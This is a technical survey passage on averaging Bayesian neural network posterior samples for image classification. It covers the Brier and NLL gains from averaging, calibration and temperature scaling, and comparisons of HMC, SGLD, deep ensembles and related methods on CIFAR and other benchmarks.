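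Underfitting is a more general explanation that doesn't compete with the others, since augmentation, clean labels and a poor prior could all lead to it. If the posterior at $T=1$ gives too much probability to weights that fit the training labels loosely, cooling will help by tightening the fit. The improvement should then appear on both training and test images, and it should disappear when the posterior at $T=1$ already fits well. A simple shortage of capacity can't be the cause, because Wenzel and colleagues found a stronger cold posterior effect in wider and deeper networks. A loose fit in individual networks isn't enough to cause the effect either. Izmailov and colleagues' HMC samples fitted the training data less closely than SGD networks did and were individually worse classifiers, yet their average at $T=1$ was better than SGD on ordinary test images.

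## Averaging the samples and recalibrating the result

The average of several networks' predictive distributions always scores at least as well as the networks do on average, under both negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score. Averaging also lowers confidence, which helps if the networks are overconfident but can make the average underconfident if they are already calibrated. Temperature scaling can correct this, provided the temperature is fitted to the average rather than to the individual networks.

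### Computing the average

The program applies softmax to each sampled network's logits, then averages the resulting probabilities. Averaging the logits before applying softmax gives a different result, the geometric mean of the probabilities rescaled to add up to one. The three networks that gave a blurred cat probabilities of 0.90, 0.15 and 0.30 for "cat" have a mean of 0.45, but averaging their logits gives 0.56. Averaging logits also allows a single network to outweigh the others. If three networks give a class 0.9, 0.9 and 0.000001 in a two-class problem, the mean probability is 0.60, while averaging the logits gives 0.04. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) points out that averaging probabilities is far more common. The integral for the Bayesian model average (BMA) also requires averaging probabilities.

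The logarithm needs some care, because computers round very small probabilities to zero. The remedy is to work with the log-probability $\ell_m$ that sample $m$ gives to the true class, which the program can compute directly from the logits. If $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest of the $M$ values, then

$$\log\bar p_y=\ell_{\max}+\log\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{\ell_m-\ell_{\max}}-\log M$$

Suppose three samples have log-probabilities of −110, −112 and −115. In 32-bit arithmetic all three probabilities round to zero, so the NLL would be infinite or would depend on an arbitrary floor. The formula gives the correct NLL, 110.97, because the largest term in the sum is always 1.

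### The gain over the average sample

Let $p_{mk}$ be the probability that sample $m$ gives to class $k$, let $\bar p_k$ be the mean over samples, and let $o_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Write each error as $(p_{mk}-\bar p_k)+(\bar p_k-o_k)$, square it and average over the samples. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the mean add up to zero, which leaves

$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}\sum_k(p_{mk}-o_k)^2}_{\text{mean sample Brier score}}=\underbrace{\sum_k(\bar p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{Brier score of the average}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}\sum_k(p_{mk}-\bar p_k)^2}_{\text{variance of the predictions}}$$

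Averaging therefore improves the Brier score by exactly the variance of the predictions, summed over classes. Abe and colleagues give the same identity, but their printed equation reverses the two scores, which would mean that averaging makes the score worse.

For NLL, the gain is the difference between the mean sample NLL and the NLL of the average:

$$\frac1M\sum_{m}(-\log p_{my})-(-\log\bar p_y)=\log\frac{\bar p_y}{\left(\prod_m p_{my}\right)^{1/M}}\;\ge\;0$$

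The fraction is the arithmetic mean of the true-class probabilities divided by their geometric mean. The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, by Jensen's inequality for convex functions, so the difference is often called the Jensen gap.

Here are three samples for one image in a two-class problem:

| | Probability of true class | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.020 |
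| Sample 2 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.320 |
| Sample 3 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.620 |
| Mean of the three scores | – | 0.973 | 0.653 |
| Score of the average | 0.533 | 0.629 | 0.436 |

The gain in Brier score doesn't depend on the label, so it can be computed from unlabelled images. For the blurred cat it is 0.29 whichever class is correct. The gain in NLL does depend on the label, and is 0.27 if the picture shows a cat, 0.60 for a dog and 0.85 for a fox. The NLL gain is largest when the probability of the true class is small and varies between samples. Averaging two samples that give the true class 0.9 and 0.8 improves NLL by only 0.002, while averaging two that give it 0.11 and 0.01 improves NLL by 0.59. In a two-class problem the Brier score improves by 0.005 in both cases.

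The average is not guaranteed to beat any one sample or a separately trained network. Sample 1 in the table beats it, and so would an SGD network that gave the true class a probability of 0.7, with an NLL of 0.357 and a Brier score of 0.180. Abe and colleagues compare ensembles with larger single networks. Averaging any set of samples that disagree gives a better score than the mean of their individual scores, so this improvement is not evidence that the samples came from the posterior or that the posterior is a good one.

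The variance also determines how much each additional sample helps. If the samples are independent and the full posterior has variance $V$, an average of $M$ samples has an expected Brier score $V/M$ above that of the full BMA. Five samples achieve 80% of the possible gain over a single sample, and ten achieve 90%. Successive samples from one chain resemble each other, so it takes more of them to achieve the same gain.

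The same formula applies to deep ensembles, with the distribution of trained networks in place of the posterior. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and got a Brier score of 0.464 with one network and 0.440 with four. From these two scores, the formula gives a variance of 0.032 and predicts scores of 0.436 for eight networks and 0.434 for fifteen. The measured scores were 0.435 and 0.432.

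### Two quantities reported as NLL

Some papers use "NLL" for the score of the average and others for the mean sample NLL, and the two can differ greatly. Sommer, Diao and colleagues list "NLL" next to the log pointwise predictive density (LPPD) in a table that includes a Vision Transformer with 22 million weights on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The LPPD is minus the NLL of the average, so the two columns would match apart from the sign if "NLL" meant the score of the average, but they don't.

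| Method | NLL of the average (minus LPPD) | Column called "NLL" |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.99 | 1.50 |
| Cyclical SGLD, largest step 0.00000005 | 0.94 | 1.59 |
| Cyclical SGLD, largest step 0.0000001 | 0.90 | 1.65 |
| Cyclical SGLD, largest step 0.0000005 | 0.81 | 2.67 |
| Cyclical SGLD, largest step 0.000001 | 0.78 | 3.49 |
| SGHMC, step 0.00015 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| SGHMC, step 0.001 | 1.02 | 6 × 10²³ |

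Sommer, Diao and colleagues don't define the second quantity for their image experiments, but it is probably the mean sample NLL. It is larger than the first in every row, as Jensen's inequality implies for such a mean. Their CIFAR-10 results also suggest this, because the mean of the ensemble members' NLLs should be close to the NLL of one member. A single network had an LPPD of −0.44, and so an NLL of 0.44, while the deep ensemble's "NLL" was 0.45 although its LPPD was −0.30.

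This reading also explains the figure of 6 × 10²³. A sampler whose steps are too large can produce a network with enormous logits, and one such network can make the mean sample NLL enormous too. It has little effect on the NLL of the averaged prediction. If one of 100 samples gives the true class a probability of zero, the averaged probability of that class falls by at most 1%, and the NLL rises by only about 0.01.

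The choice between the two quantities can reverse a conclusion. In the four rows for cyclical SGLD, larger steps improve the NLL of the averaged prediction but worsen the average NLL of the individual samples, probably because larger steps spread the samples further apart, so each is worse alone but they complement one another better. Anyone comparing NLLs from different papers therefore has to check in the paper or its code whether the averaging happens inside or outside the logarithm. Only averaging inside the logarithm measures the prediction that a Bayesian average makes.

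### When the Bayesian average is the best prediction

No prediction can do better on average than the BMA if the true weights are drawn from the prior and the network with those weights then generates both the training labels and the label of a new image. Given the training data, the weights follow the posterior, so the BMA gives the correct probability of each label for the new image. Because NLL is strictly proper, any other predictive distribution $r$ has a higher expected NLL, and the excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $r$ from the BMA. Madigan and Raftery stated this advantage over any single model in 1994. The same argument works for the Brier score, where the excess is the squared distance between $r$ and the BMA.

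The result holds on average over all the true weights that the prior allows, so a single network can still score better than the model average on a particular dataset. It also assumes an exact posterior, the correct prior and the correct likelihood, none of which is guaranteed for an image classifier.

### When the model is wrong

If no setting of the weights gives the true probabilities, the model is misspecified, and the posterior may then be a poor choice of distribution to average over. The reason lies in what the posterior optimizes. Among all distributions $q$ over weights, it is the one that minimizes

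$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[-\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\right]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\text{prior})$$

Substituting Bayes' rule turns the expression into $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\text{posterior})$ minus the constant $\log p(\mathcal{D})$, so it is smallest when $q$ is the posterior. The first term of the original expression is the mean sample NLL on the training images, multiplied by the number of images. The posterior therefore favours weights that predict well individually, and nothing in the expression rewards samples for making different mistakes.

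More data can make the BMA worse. Suppose half of a set of indistinguishable photographs show cats, and the model has only two possible settings of the weights. The first always gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the second always gives it 0.2. Their expected NLLs are 1.204 and 0.916, so the second fits better. An equal mixture of the two would predict 0.55 and have an NLL of 0.698, close to the best possible value of 0.693. But after 100 photographs, half of them cats, the likelihood favours the second setting by a factor of about three trillion, so the BMA is practically 0.2, with an NLL of 0.916. The first setting, whose overestimate would have offset the second's underestimate, now has almost no influence on the prediction.

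*Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) analyses this problem with PAC-Bayes bounds, which are upper limits on the expected loss on new data that hold with high probability. The Bayesian posterior minimizes a first-order bound, which can be loose when the model is misspecified. Masegosa proposes algorithms that minimize tighter bounds and produce a different distribution over weights. One example is a linear regression with noisier data than the model assumes. *PAC$^m$-Bayes* (2020) addresses the same gap between the loss of the separate samples and the loss of their average. It computes the training loss from the averaged prediction of several weight samples, a change that takes one line of code.

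These results show that the posterior is not always the best distribution to average over, but they don't show that it is a bad one for image classifiers. Deep networks are far more flexible than a model with two settings, and the HMC average at the ordinary posterior temperature beat SGD on clean CIFAR-10 images. The gain from using a better distribution has to be measured case by case.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

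The confidence of the averaged prediction can't exceed the mean confidence of the samples, because no sample gives the averaged prediction's top class a higher probability than it gives its own top class. The two are equal only when all samples have the same top class.

Wu and Gales (2021) conclude in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if every network's mean confidence over the test images equals its accuracy, and the same is true of the ensemble that averages their predictions, then the ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average. In practice ensembles usually are more accurate, so an ensemble of networks calibrated in this sense will usually be underconfident. Averaging does preserve a weaker property. If every network's mean probability for each class matches the frequency of that class, the ensemble's does too.

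Rahaman and Thiery measure the effect for two classes by subtracting the mean of $p(1-p)$, the score expected if the predicted probabilities were right, from the one-component Brier score. The difference is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. Averaging lowers the Brier score by the variance of the predictions across classifiers and raises the mean of $p(1-p)$ by the same amount, so the difference falls by twice the variance. The average of calibrated classifiers that disagree is therefore always underconfident.

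This is compatible with the optimality of the BMA, because posterior samples are not calibrated even when the model and prior are right. In that case, the BMA's confidence matches its accuracy. The samples' mean confidence is at least as high as the BMA's, and their mean accuracy is no higher, so they are overconfident whenever they disagree about the top class. Averaging removes exactly this overconfidence, which networks calibrated by some other means do not have.

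Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and two calibrated classifiers tell them apart, one using only ear shape and the other only fur. Ear shape and fur are independent given the animal. Each classifier assigns the correct animal a probability of 0.8 in 80% of cases and 0.2 in the rest. When both assign "cat" 0.8, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, so the true probability of a cat is 0.94, but the average is still 0.8. When they disagree, both the average and the true probability are 0.5.

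| | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| Average of the two | 0.429 | 0.262 |
| Correct combination | 0.374 | 0.235 |

The average scores better than either classifier, although it is the only one of the three that isn't calibrated. Its refinement is better because it separates cases where the evidence agrees from cases where it conflicts. If both classifiers used the same evidence, they would never disagree and 0.8 would be correct. Neural networks trained on the same photographs share much of their evidence, so they should need less correction than the cat and dog classifiers.

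### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the usual repair for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. It raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$p_k(\tau)=\frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

For a single network, this is the same as dividing its logits by the softmax temperature $\tau$. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.67 at $\tau=1$, 0.51 at $\tau=2$ and 0.87 at $\tau=0.5$. Temperatures above 1 therefore correct overconfidence, and those below 1 correct underconfidence. In the cat and dog example, $\tau=0.5$ squares the odds. This turns 4 to 1 into 16 to 1 and leaves even odds unchanged, which fully corrects the average.

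Researchers choose $\tau$ by minimizing NLL on validation images with the weights fixed. More flexible corrections have a separate parameter for every class or pair of classes. Rahaman and Thiery found that these corrections overfitted and so had no significant advantage when validation images were scarce.

With several networks, the temperature can enter at three points:

- **Individual scaling** fits a temperature to each network's own predictions and averages the scaled probabilities.
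- **Joint scaling** applies one temperature to all the networks and chooses the value that gives their average the lowest NLL.
- **Pool-then-calibrate** averages the unscaled probabilities and fits one temperature to the result.

Pool-then-calibrate never changes which class the average ranks first. The other two can, because they scale the probabilities before adding them up.

### Scaling before and after pooling

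Rahaman and Thiery compared different orders of averaging and recalibrating on CIFAR-100, using ResNets trained on the full training set. Expected calibration error (ECE) is in percentage points.

| | NLL | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, unscaled | 1.17 | 0.411 | 9.8 | 70.8% |
| Single networks, scaled | 1.07 | 0.396 | 2.1 | 70.8% |
| Average of unscaled networks | 0.782 | 0.308 | 5.9 | 78.4% |
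| Average of scaled networks | 0.859 | 0.331 | 13.2 | 78.4% |
| Average scaled after pooling (pool-then-calibrate) | 0.770 | 0.303 | 3.4 | 78.4% |

Calibrating each network before averaging improves the individual networks but makes their average worse on every measure except accuracy. The variance identity explains part of this. Subtracting the average's score from the single networks' score gives a variance of 0.103 without scaling and 0.065 with it. Scaling moved the networks' probabilities closer together, so averaging improved the score less, and this outweighed the improvement in the individual networks' scores.

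Averaging the samples first and then recalibrating gives the best NLL, but it is only slightly better than averaging without recalibration. The unscaled networks were moderately overconfident, and averaging alone corrected much of that. Most of the average's advantage over a single network remains when both are recalibrated, with an NLL of 0.770 for the average and 1.07 for the single network. The calibrated log-likelihood, a common basis for such comparisons, likewise recalibrates both models before comparing them.

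### Mixup and underconfident networks

Averaging is riskier when the training method already makes networks underconfident. Mixup, a form of data augmentation, trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". This discourages extreme probabilities, and in Rahaman and Thiery's experiments more mixup generally lowered confidence.

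They tested pool-then-calibrate with 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a setting in which ordinary networks are badly overconfident. A single network without mixup had an ECE of 20.7 points and an NLL of 1.51. Mixup reduced the ECE to 7.0 and the NLL to 1.03. Averaging 30 mixup networks improved the NLL to 0.96 and the Brier score from 0.463 to 0.431, but it doubled the ECE to 13.9. Pool-then-calibrate brought the ECE down to 3.3 and the NLL to 0.91, even though it held back 50 of the 1,000 images to fit the temperature. Reporting only the NLL and Brier score would have made plain averaging look like a clear success and hidden the damage to calibration.

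The problem also occurs with methods other than deep ensembles. Rahaman and Thiery tested two model averaging methods that take less compute, using mixup on the full CIFAR datasets. SWAG draws weights from a normal distribution fitted to the path of SGD, and MC-dropout switches off random units at test time. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised the ECE from 3.3 to 5.5 points for SWAG and from 4.9 to 9.1 for MC-dropout.

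In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature for the pooled predictions was below 1. They suggest that a related mechanism may cause the cold posterior effect, since a cold posterior also sharpens the average. This can't explain the effect in general, because cooling made the CIFAR-10 results worse when Izmailov and colleagues ran the sampler without augmentation. Augmentation might still produce underconfident samples that benefit from both cooling the posterior and lowering the temperature of the pooled predictions.

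### Choosing the temperature for the average

The order of scaling and pooling matters less than which prediction the temperature is meant to calibrate. Rahaman and Thiery found that joint scaling, which also scales before pooling, performed about as well as pool-then-calibrate. Its temperature left the individual networks slightly overconfident, and averaging removed the excess confidence.

The score used to fit the temperature also matters. Wu and Gales chose temperatures that minimized ECE, and on CIFAR-100 this sometimes damaged NLL. For an ensemble of 100-layer DenseNets, scaling after pooling lowered the ECE from 2.5 to 1.8 points but raised the NLL from 0.670 to 0.685. Both measures improved with Wide ResNets. Wu and Gales also tried a separate temperature for each of six confidence ranges, which suits an ensemble that is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. This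 reduced the Wide ResNets' ECE from 1.8 to 1.2 points but did not improve the results for 121-layer DenseNets, which were already well calibrated.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, fitted temperatures by NLL and tested how much the choice between individual and joint scaling matters for strong networks. They trained four Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and held back 5% of the training images for validation. The unscaled ensemble had an ECE of 0.9 points, which individual scaling raised to 1.3 and joint scaling lowered to 0.5. The NLL was 0.134 without scaling, 0.136 with individual scaling and 0.133 with joint scaling, so the effect on the proper score was about 1%. Joint scaling and pool-then-calibrate also gave nearly identical results. On a molecule classification task, however, joint scaling made the ensemble's ECE worse.

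Holding back images for validation can make the ensemble worse, because the networks can't train on them. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt held back only 50 images, the unscaled ensemble had an NLL of 0.129. Holding back 2,500 raised the NLL to 0.134, an increase larger than the reduction from joint scaling. With 500 images held back, joint scaling reduced the ECE from 0.9 to 0.6 points and left the NLL at 0.129.

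A very small validation set can make joint scaling fail badly. With 100 images, joint scaling gave a mean NLL of 1.05 over ten runs, compared with 0.130 without scaling, and the large standard error suggests that one failed run accounts for nearly all of the difference. The network probably classified every validation image correctly in that run. The validation NLL then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the fitted temperature makes every prediction almost certain, including the wrong ones in the test set. At an error rate of 4%, a network makes no mistakes on about one in 60 sets of 100 images. Rahaman and Thiery could use just 50 images because their networks, trained on so little data, misclassified about 30% of them.

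The same mismatch between the separate networks and their average affects other settings. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that the best weight decay for four Wide ResNets together was about a quarter lower than for one, and using it lowered the ensemble's NLL from 0.129 to 0.127. Stopping all the networks when their average stopped improving, rather than each at its own best point, also lowered the ensembles' error and NLL. The networks trained for longer and generally became worse calibrated individually, but the calibration of their average did not worsen, and temperature scaling afterwards gave no significant further benefit.

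## Comparing the average with a single trained network

On test images that resemble the training images, an average over weight samples usually has a better negative log-likelihood (NLL) and Brier score than a single network of the same design. But the average takes more computation, and temperature scaling can give a single network part of the improvement. The Bayesian advantage therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers trained the single network and whether they recalibrated it.

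### The HMC study on CIFAR

Izmailov and colleagues compared the average of their 720 HMC samples with several methods that need less computation, including a single SGD network, a deep ensemble of 50 networks and several stochastic-gradient samplers. Every method used the same ResNet and the same 40,960 training images, without augmentation. One of the samplers, SGLD, ran for 10,000 epochs and produced 900 samples. They also tested mean-field variational inference, which fits a separate normal distribution to each weight. They started it from an SGD solution and averaged the predictions of 50 samples.

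The CIFAR-10 results below are means over three runs of each method.

| | Accuracy | Same class as HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

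The last two columns compare each method's predictions with HMC's. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two predictive distributions, averaged over images, so identical predictions give 0. In the HMC row, both columns compare one chain with the average of the other two.

HMC made more than a third fewer errors than the single network and also beat the ensemble of 50. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a better log-likelihood than SGD, the deep ensemble, SGLD and variational inference. This log-likelihood depended on accurate sampling. In test runs of 50 iterations without the accept-or-reject step, the average's NLL rose from 0.331 at the smallest step size to 0.895 at the largest, which was 50 times the smallest.

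Only SGD had a markedly worse expected calibration error (ECE) than the other methods. It was very overconfident on CIFAR-10, while HMC and the other averages were somewhat underconfident. The deep ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated. HMC had a better log-likelihood than the deep ensemble despite slightly worse calibration, so its lead must come from refinement. A softmax temperature below 1 would probably have increased that lead. HMC's lead over the single network is harder to interpret, because temperature scaling could have removed much of SGD's overconfidence.

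The gain in accuracy didn't require full HMC. Cyclical SGHMC matched it, and SGLD came within 0.3 points with about one six-thousandth of the computation. The samplers that used less computation still made different predictions from HMC. Cyclical SGHMC, the closest of them, predicted a different class from HMC on 7.3% of the images, while HMC's own chains differed from each other on 6.0%. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method has approximated the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues write that the deep ensemble was closer to HMC in total variation on CIFAR-10 than SGLD and SGHMC were, but by their figures it was slightly further away.

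The study is more informative about posteriors than about practical use. The HMC runs took about 2,400 times as much computation as training 50 networks for 500 epochs each would. Leaving out data augmentation also made all the classifiers less accurate than usual. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) reports accuracies of 94% to 96% for single networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random flips and shifts, well above HMC's 89.6%. Those networks were larger and were trained on all 50,000 training images, so augmentation isn't the only difference. Augmentation and averaging both reduce overfitting, so leaving out augmentation probably hurt the single network more than the HMC average.

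### Larger sampling budgets on smaller networks

Kobialka and colleagues used far larger sampling budgets than earlier work, with 10 million posterior samples in one experiment, but on smaller networks. They wanted to know how extra neurons change the shape of the posterior. Their simplest example is a linear network with one input, one output and $M$ hidden neurons:

$$f(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_{1,m}\,w_{2,m}\,x$$

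The predictions depend only on the sum of the products $w_{1,m}w_{2,m}$, which the data fix at $\beta$. With one neuron and a positive $\beta$, the two weights must have the same sign. The posterior then has two separate arms, and a chain in one arm can reach the other only by crossing a region where the network fits badly. With more neurons, each product can vary more because the others can offset the change. If the products of $M$ neurons sum exactly to $\beta$, the covariance between the two weights of a neuron is $\beta/M$. For $\beta=1$ that is 0.1 with ten neurons and 0.01 with a hundred, so the distribution of any one pair becomes nearly round, much like the prior.

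This helps explain why, in the HMC study, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one when the total computation was held fixed. A single chain could apparently reach quite different functions, so large networks may be easier to sample than their number of weights suggests. The comparisons on image data are more useful for judging whether their averages are worth the computation.

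### SMILE on CIFAR-10

Sommer and colleagues tested SMILE, their small-batch sampler, on a ResNet-18. Each chain started from a trained network and supplied 100 samples. The table gives the results for one network or chain and for an average over eight. The NLLs are the LPPD values they reported, with the sign changed.

| | Accuracy, one | NLL, one | Accuracy, eight | NLL, eight | Brier score, eight |
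|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 85.4% | 0.439 | 90.0% | 0.303 | 0.155 |
| SGHMC | 87.2% | 0.387 | 91.0% | 0.291 | 0.139 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 88.4% | 0.365 | 91.4% | 0.258 | 0.126 |
| SMILE | 88.0% | 0.354 | 91.0% | 0.276 | 0.134 |
| SMILE, preconditioned | 88.6% | 0.355 | 91.4% | 0.260 | 0.126 |

One SMILE chain has a much better NLL than one trained network. Eight trained networks without any sampling do better still, even though they use only eight sets of weights and the chain uses 100. Sampling around each of the eight networks lowers the NLL by a further 0.043 and the Brier score by 0.029. Separate starting points therefore account for most of the improvement, and sampling adds a smaller but clear gain. This gain doesn't depend on SMILE, since cyclical SGLD, a much older method, matched preconditioned SMILE on both scores.

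The baselines here were weak. An accuracy of 85.4% is low for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and even the eight networks together reached only 90.0%. Sommer and colleagues also ran a Laplace approximation, which samples from a normal distribution centred on a trained network. With the same architecture and a single trained network, it reached an accuracy of 89.2%, though its NLL was 0.453. Sampling around one network rarely improves accuracy by nearly four points, so the network they sampled around was probably much better than the one in the first row. The single VGG16 networks that Ashukha and colleagues trained had an NLL of 0.223 after recalibration, better than any average in the table. Better training might therefore have produced some of the improvement that came from sampling.

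In their Vision Transformer experiment on Imagenette, Sommer and colleagues averaged over four networks or chains.

| | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 76.9% | 0.986 | 0.337 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 76.4% | 0.782 | 0.333 |
| SMILE, preconditioned | 77.3% | 0.771 | 0.311 |

Cyclical SGLD improves the NLL by 0.204, although its accuracy is slightly lower than the ensemble's and its Brier score is almost the same. We would expect this if the ensemble made some very confident errors and sampling mainly made them less confident. Temperature scaling could have done the same for the ensemble with very little computation, but the comparison used unscaled predictions. SMILE improves the Brier score more, so part of its improvement may come from better refinement.

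### SGLD on a small budget

Samplers can also do much worse than a single network. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variational method that separates weight changes that affect the training loss from those that don't. One of its baselines was SGLD, run for 300 epochs with one sample every 50 epochs after a burn-in of 50, which allows five samples.

| | Single network, accuracy | SGLD, accuracy | Single network, NLL | SGLD, NLL |
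|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.6% | 99.0% | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.3% | 89.9% | 0.410 | 0.316 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.7% | 69.8% | 0.201 | 1.935 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 49.5% | 0.536 | 2.409 |

SGLD beat the single network on the two easy datasets, where the network had about 44,000 weights, and failed on the two harder ones, where it had about 272,000. Fadel and colleagues suspect that training was too short or the settings were wrong. The HMC study supports them, since SGLD reached 89.3% on CIFAR-10 there with a similar network and 33 times as many epochs. The failure therefore shows how much computation SGLD needs but is little evidence about the posterior. It still matters in practice because 300 epochs is a normal length of training for a network on CIFAR-10.

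On CIFAR-10, VIKING improved on the single network, with an accuracy of 87.7% and an NLL of 0.407. A Laplace approximation restricted to the last layer did about as well, with an accuracy of 89.4% and an NLL of 0.406. The single network was again a weak baseline, and averaging five separately trained copies of it gave an accuracy of 91.9%.

Some of the scores in this comparison are hard to believe. On Fashion-MNIST, the ensemble of five has an NLL of 0.670, while a single network trained with the same settings has 0.410. The NLL of an averaged prediction can't exceed the mean NLL of the members, so either the members were much worse than the single network or the figure isn't the NLL of the averaged prediction. The ECE column can't contain the usual ECE. In any confidence bin, the gap between accuracy and mean confidence is at most the bin's error rate plus one minus its mean confidence.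 The ECE is a weighted average of these gaps, so the same limit applies to it, using the overall error rate and mean confidence. The single network on MNIST had an error rate of 0.014 and a mean confidence of 0.996, so its ECE could be at most 0.018, but the reported value is 0.247. The accuracies are safer to use than the ensemble's NLL or any of the calibration figures.

### Recalibrating every method

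Ashukha and colleagues argue that comparing log-likelihoods is fair only when every method uses its best softmax temperature. Training leaves each network at some temperature that nobody chose, and that temperature can be far from the best one for new images. The ranking of methods can then reflect these accidental temperatures. They propose the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood after temperature scaling:

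$$\text{CLL}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i,y_i}(\hat\tau)$$

Here $p_{i,y_i}(\hat\tau)$ is the scaled probability of the correct class for test image $i$, and $\hat\tau$ is the temperature that gives the best log-likelihood on other labelled images. For an average, the scaling applies to the averaged prediction. The calibrated NLL is the negative of this quantity. It is almost the same as the estimate of refinement that Berta and colleagues use, and it includes any calibration error that a single temperature can't remove.

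The remaining question is which images to use for fitting $\hat\tau$. CIFAR has no official validation set. Holding back training images would make the networks worse than those in other papers, which train on all 50,000. Setting aside part of the test set avoids this but leaves fewer images for scoring, so the result is noisier. Ashukha and colleagues reduce the noise with test-time cross-validation:

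1. Split the test images at random into two halves.
2. Fit the temperature on one half and score the other half with it.
3. Swap the halves, so that every image gets a score from a temperature it did not influence.
4. Repeat with five random splits and average the results.

The procedure uses test labels, so it is suitable for evaluating methods but not for preparing a classifier for use.

They applied it to four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The next table gives the calibrated NLL on CIFAR-10 for a single network and for averages of ten samples or networks. K-FAC Laplace is a Laplace approximation with a simplified covariance matrix.

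| | VGG16 | ResNet-110 | ResNet-164 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| K-FAC Laplace | 0.201 | 0.153 | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Variational inference | 0.184 | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.127 |
| SWAG | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 0.176 | 0.138 | 0.131 | 0.114 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.148 | 0.112 | 0.107 | 0.095 |

After recalibration, the Laplace approximation and variational inference have almost no advantage over a single network, except on VGG16. Both looked clearly better before recalibration, so most of their apparent benefit was a correction that one fitted number could provide. SWAG and cyclical SGLD still have a real advantage. With ten samples, cyclical SGLD lowers the calibrated NLL of the two ResNets by 8% to 9%, while averaging ten separately trained networks lowers it by about 25%.

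Cyclical SGLD gains more on CIFAR-100. With 100 samples of a ResNet-110, it reduced the calibrated NLL from 0.848 to 0.630 and the error rate from 22.7% to 18.1%. Recalibration explains most of the advantage of averaging over weights for methods that stay close to one trained network, but much less of it for methods that visit several regions of weight space.

Recalibration can also reverse a ranking. On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues gave each member of a deep ensemble a different random crop of the test image. The crops improved the ensemble's accuracy but worsened its log-likelihood without temperature scaling. With temperature scaling, the ensemble with random crops had the better log-likelihood too.

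A single network can sometimes match Bayesian methods by classifying several randomly flipped and shifted copies of an image and averaging the probabilities. With ten copies on CIFAR-10, the calibrated NLL was 0.174 for VGG16, 0.134 for ResNet-110 and 0.114 for WideResNet. These results are as good as those from ten plain samples of cyclical SGLD, or slightly better, and they require the same number of passes through a network and no sampler. On CIFAR-100, however, 100 copies brought a single ResNet-110 only to 0.775, compared with 0.630 for 100 samples of cyclical SGLD.

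### How many trained networks a sampler is worth

It is hard to judge whether an NLL of 0.138 is much better than 0.150, so Ashukha and colleagues translate scores into ensemble sizes. A method's deep ensemble equivalent is the smallest number of separately trained networks whose averaged predictions match or beat its calibrated log-likelihood. For example, if two networks had a calibrated NLL of 0.20 and three had 0.18, a method with 0.188 would be equivalent to 2.6 networks by linear interpolation. To measure this scale accurately, they trained 128 networks for each combination of architecture and CIFAR dataset, just over a thousand in all.

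On CIFAR-10, 100 samples were worth this many networks:

| | VGG16 | ResNet-110 | ResNet-164 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 10.5 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 33.8 | 32.6 | 17.2 | 100.0 |

On CIFAR-100, 100 samples of cyclical SGLD performed as well as an ensemble of between 12.2 and 28.2 networks. Variational inference and SWAG stop improving early because all their samples come from near one solution. For SWAG on ResNet-110, going from 10 to 100 samples raised the equivalent ensemble size only from 1.5 to 2.0 networks.

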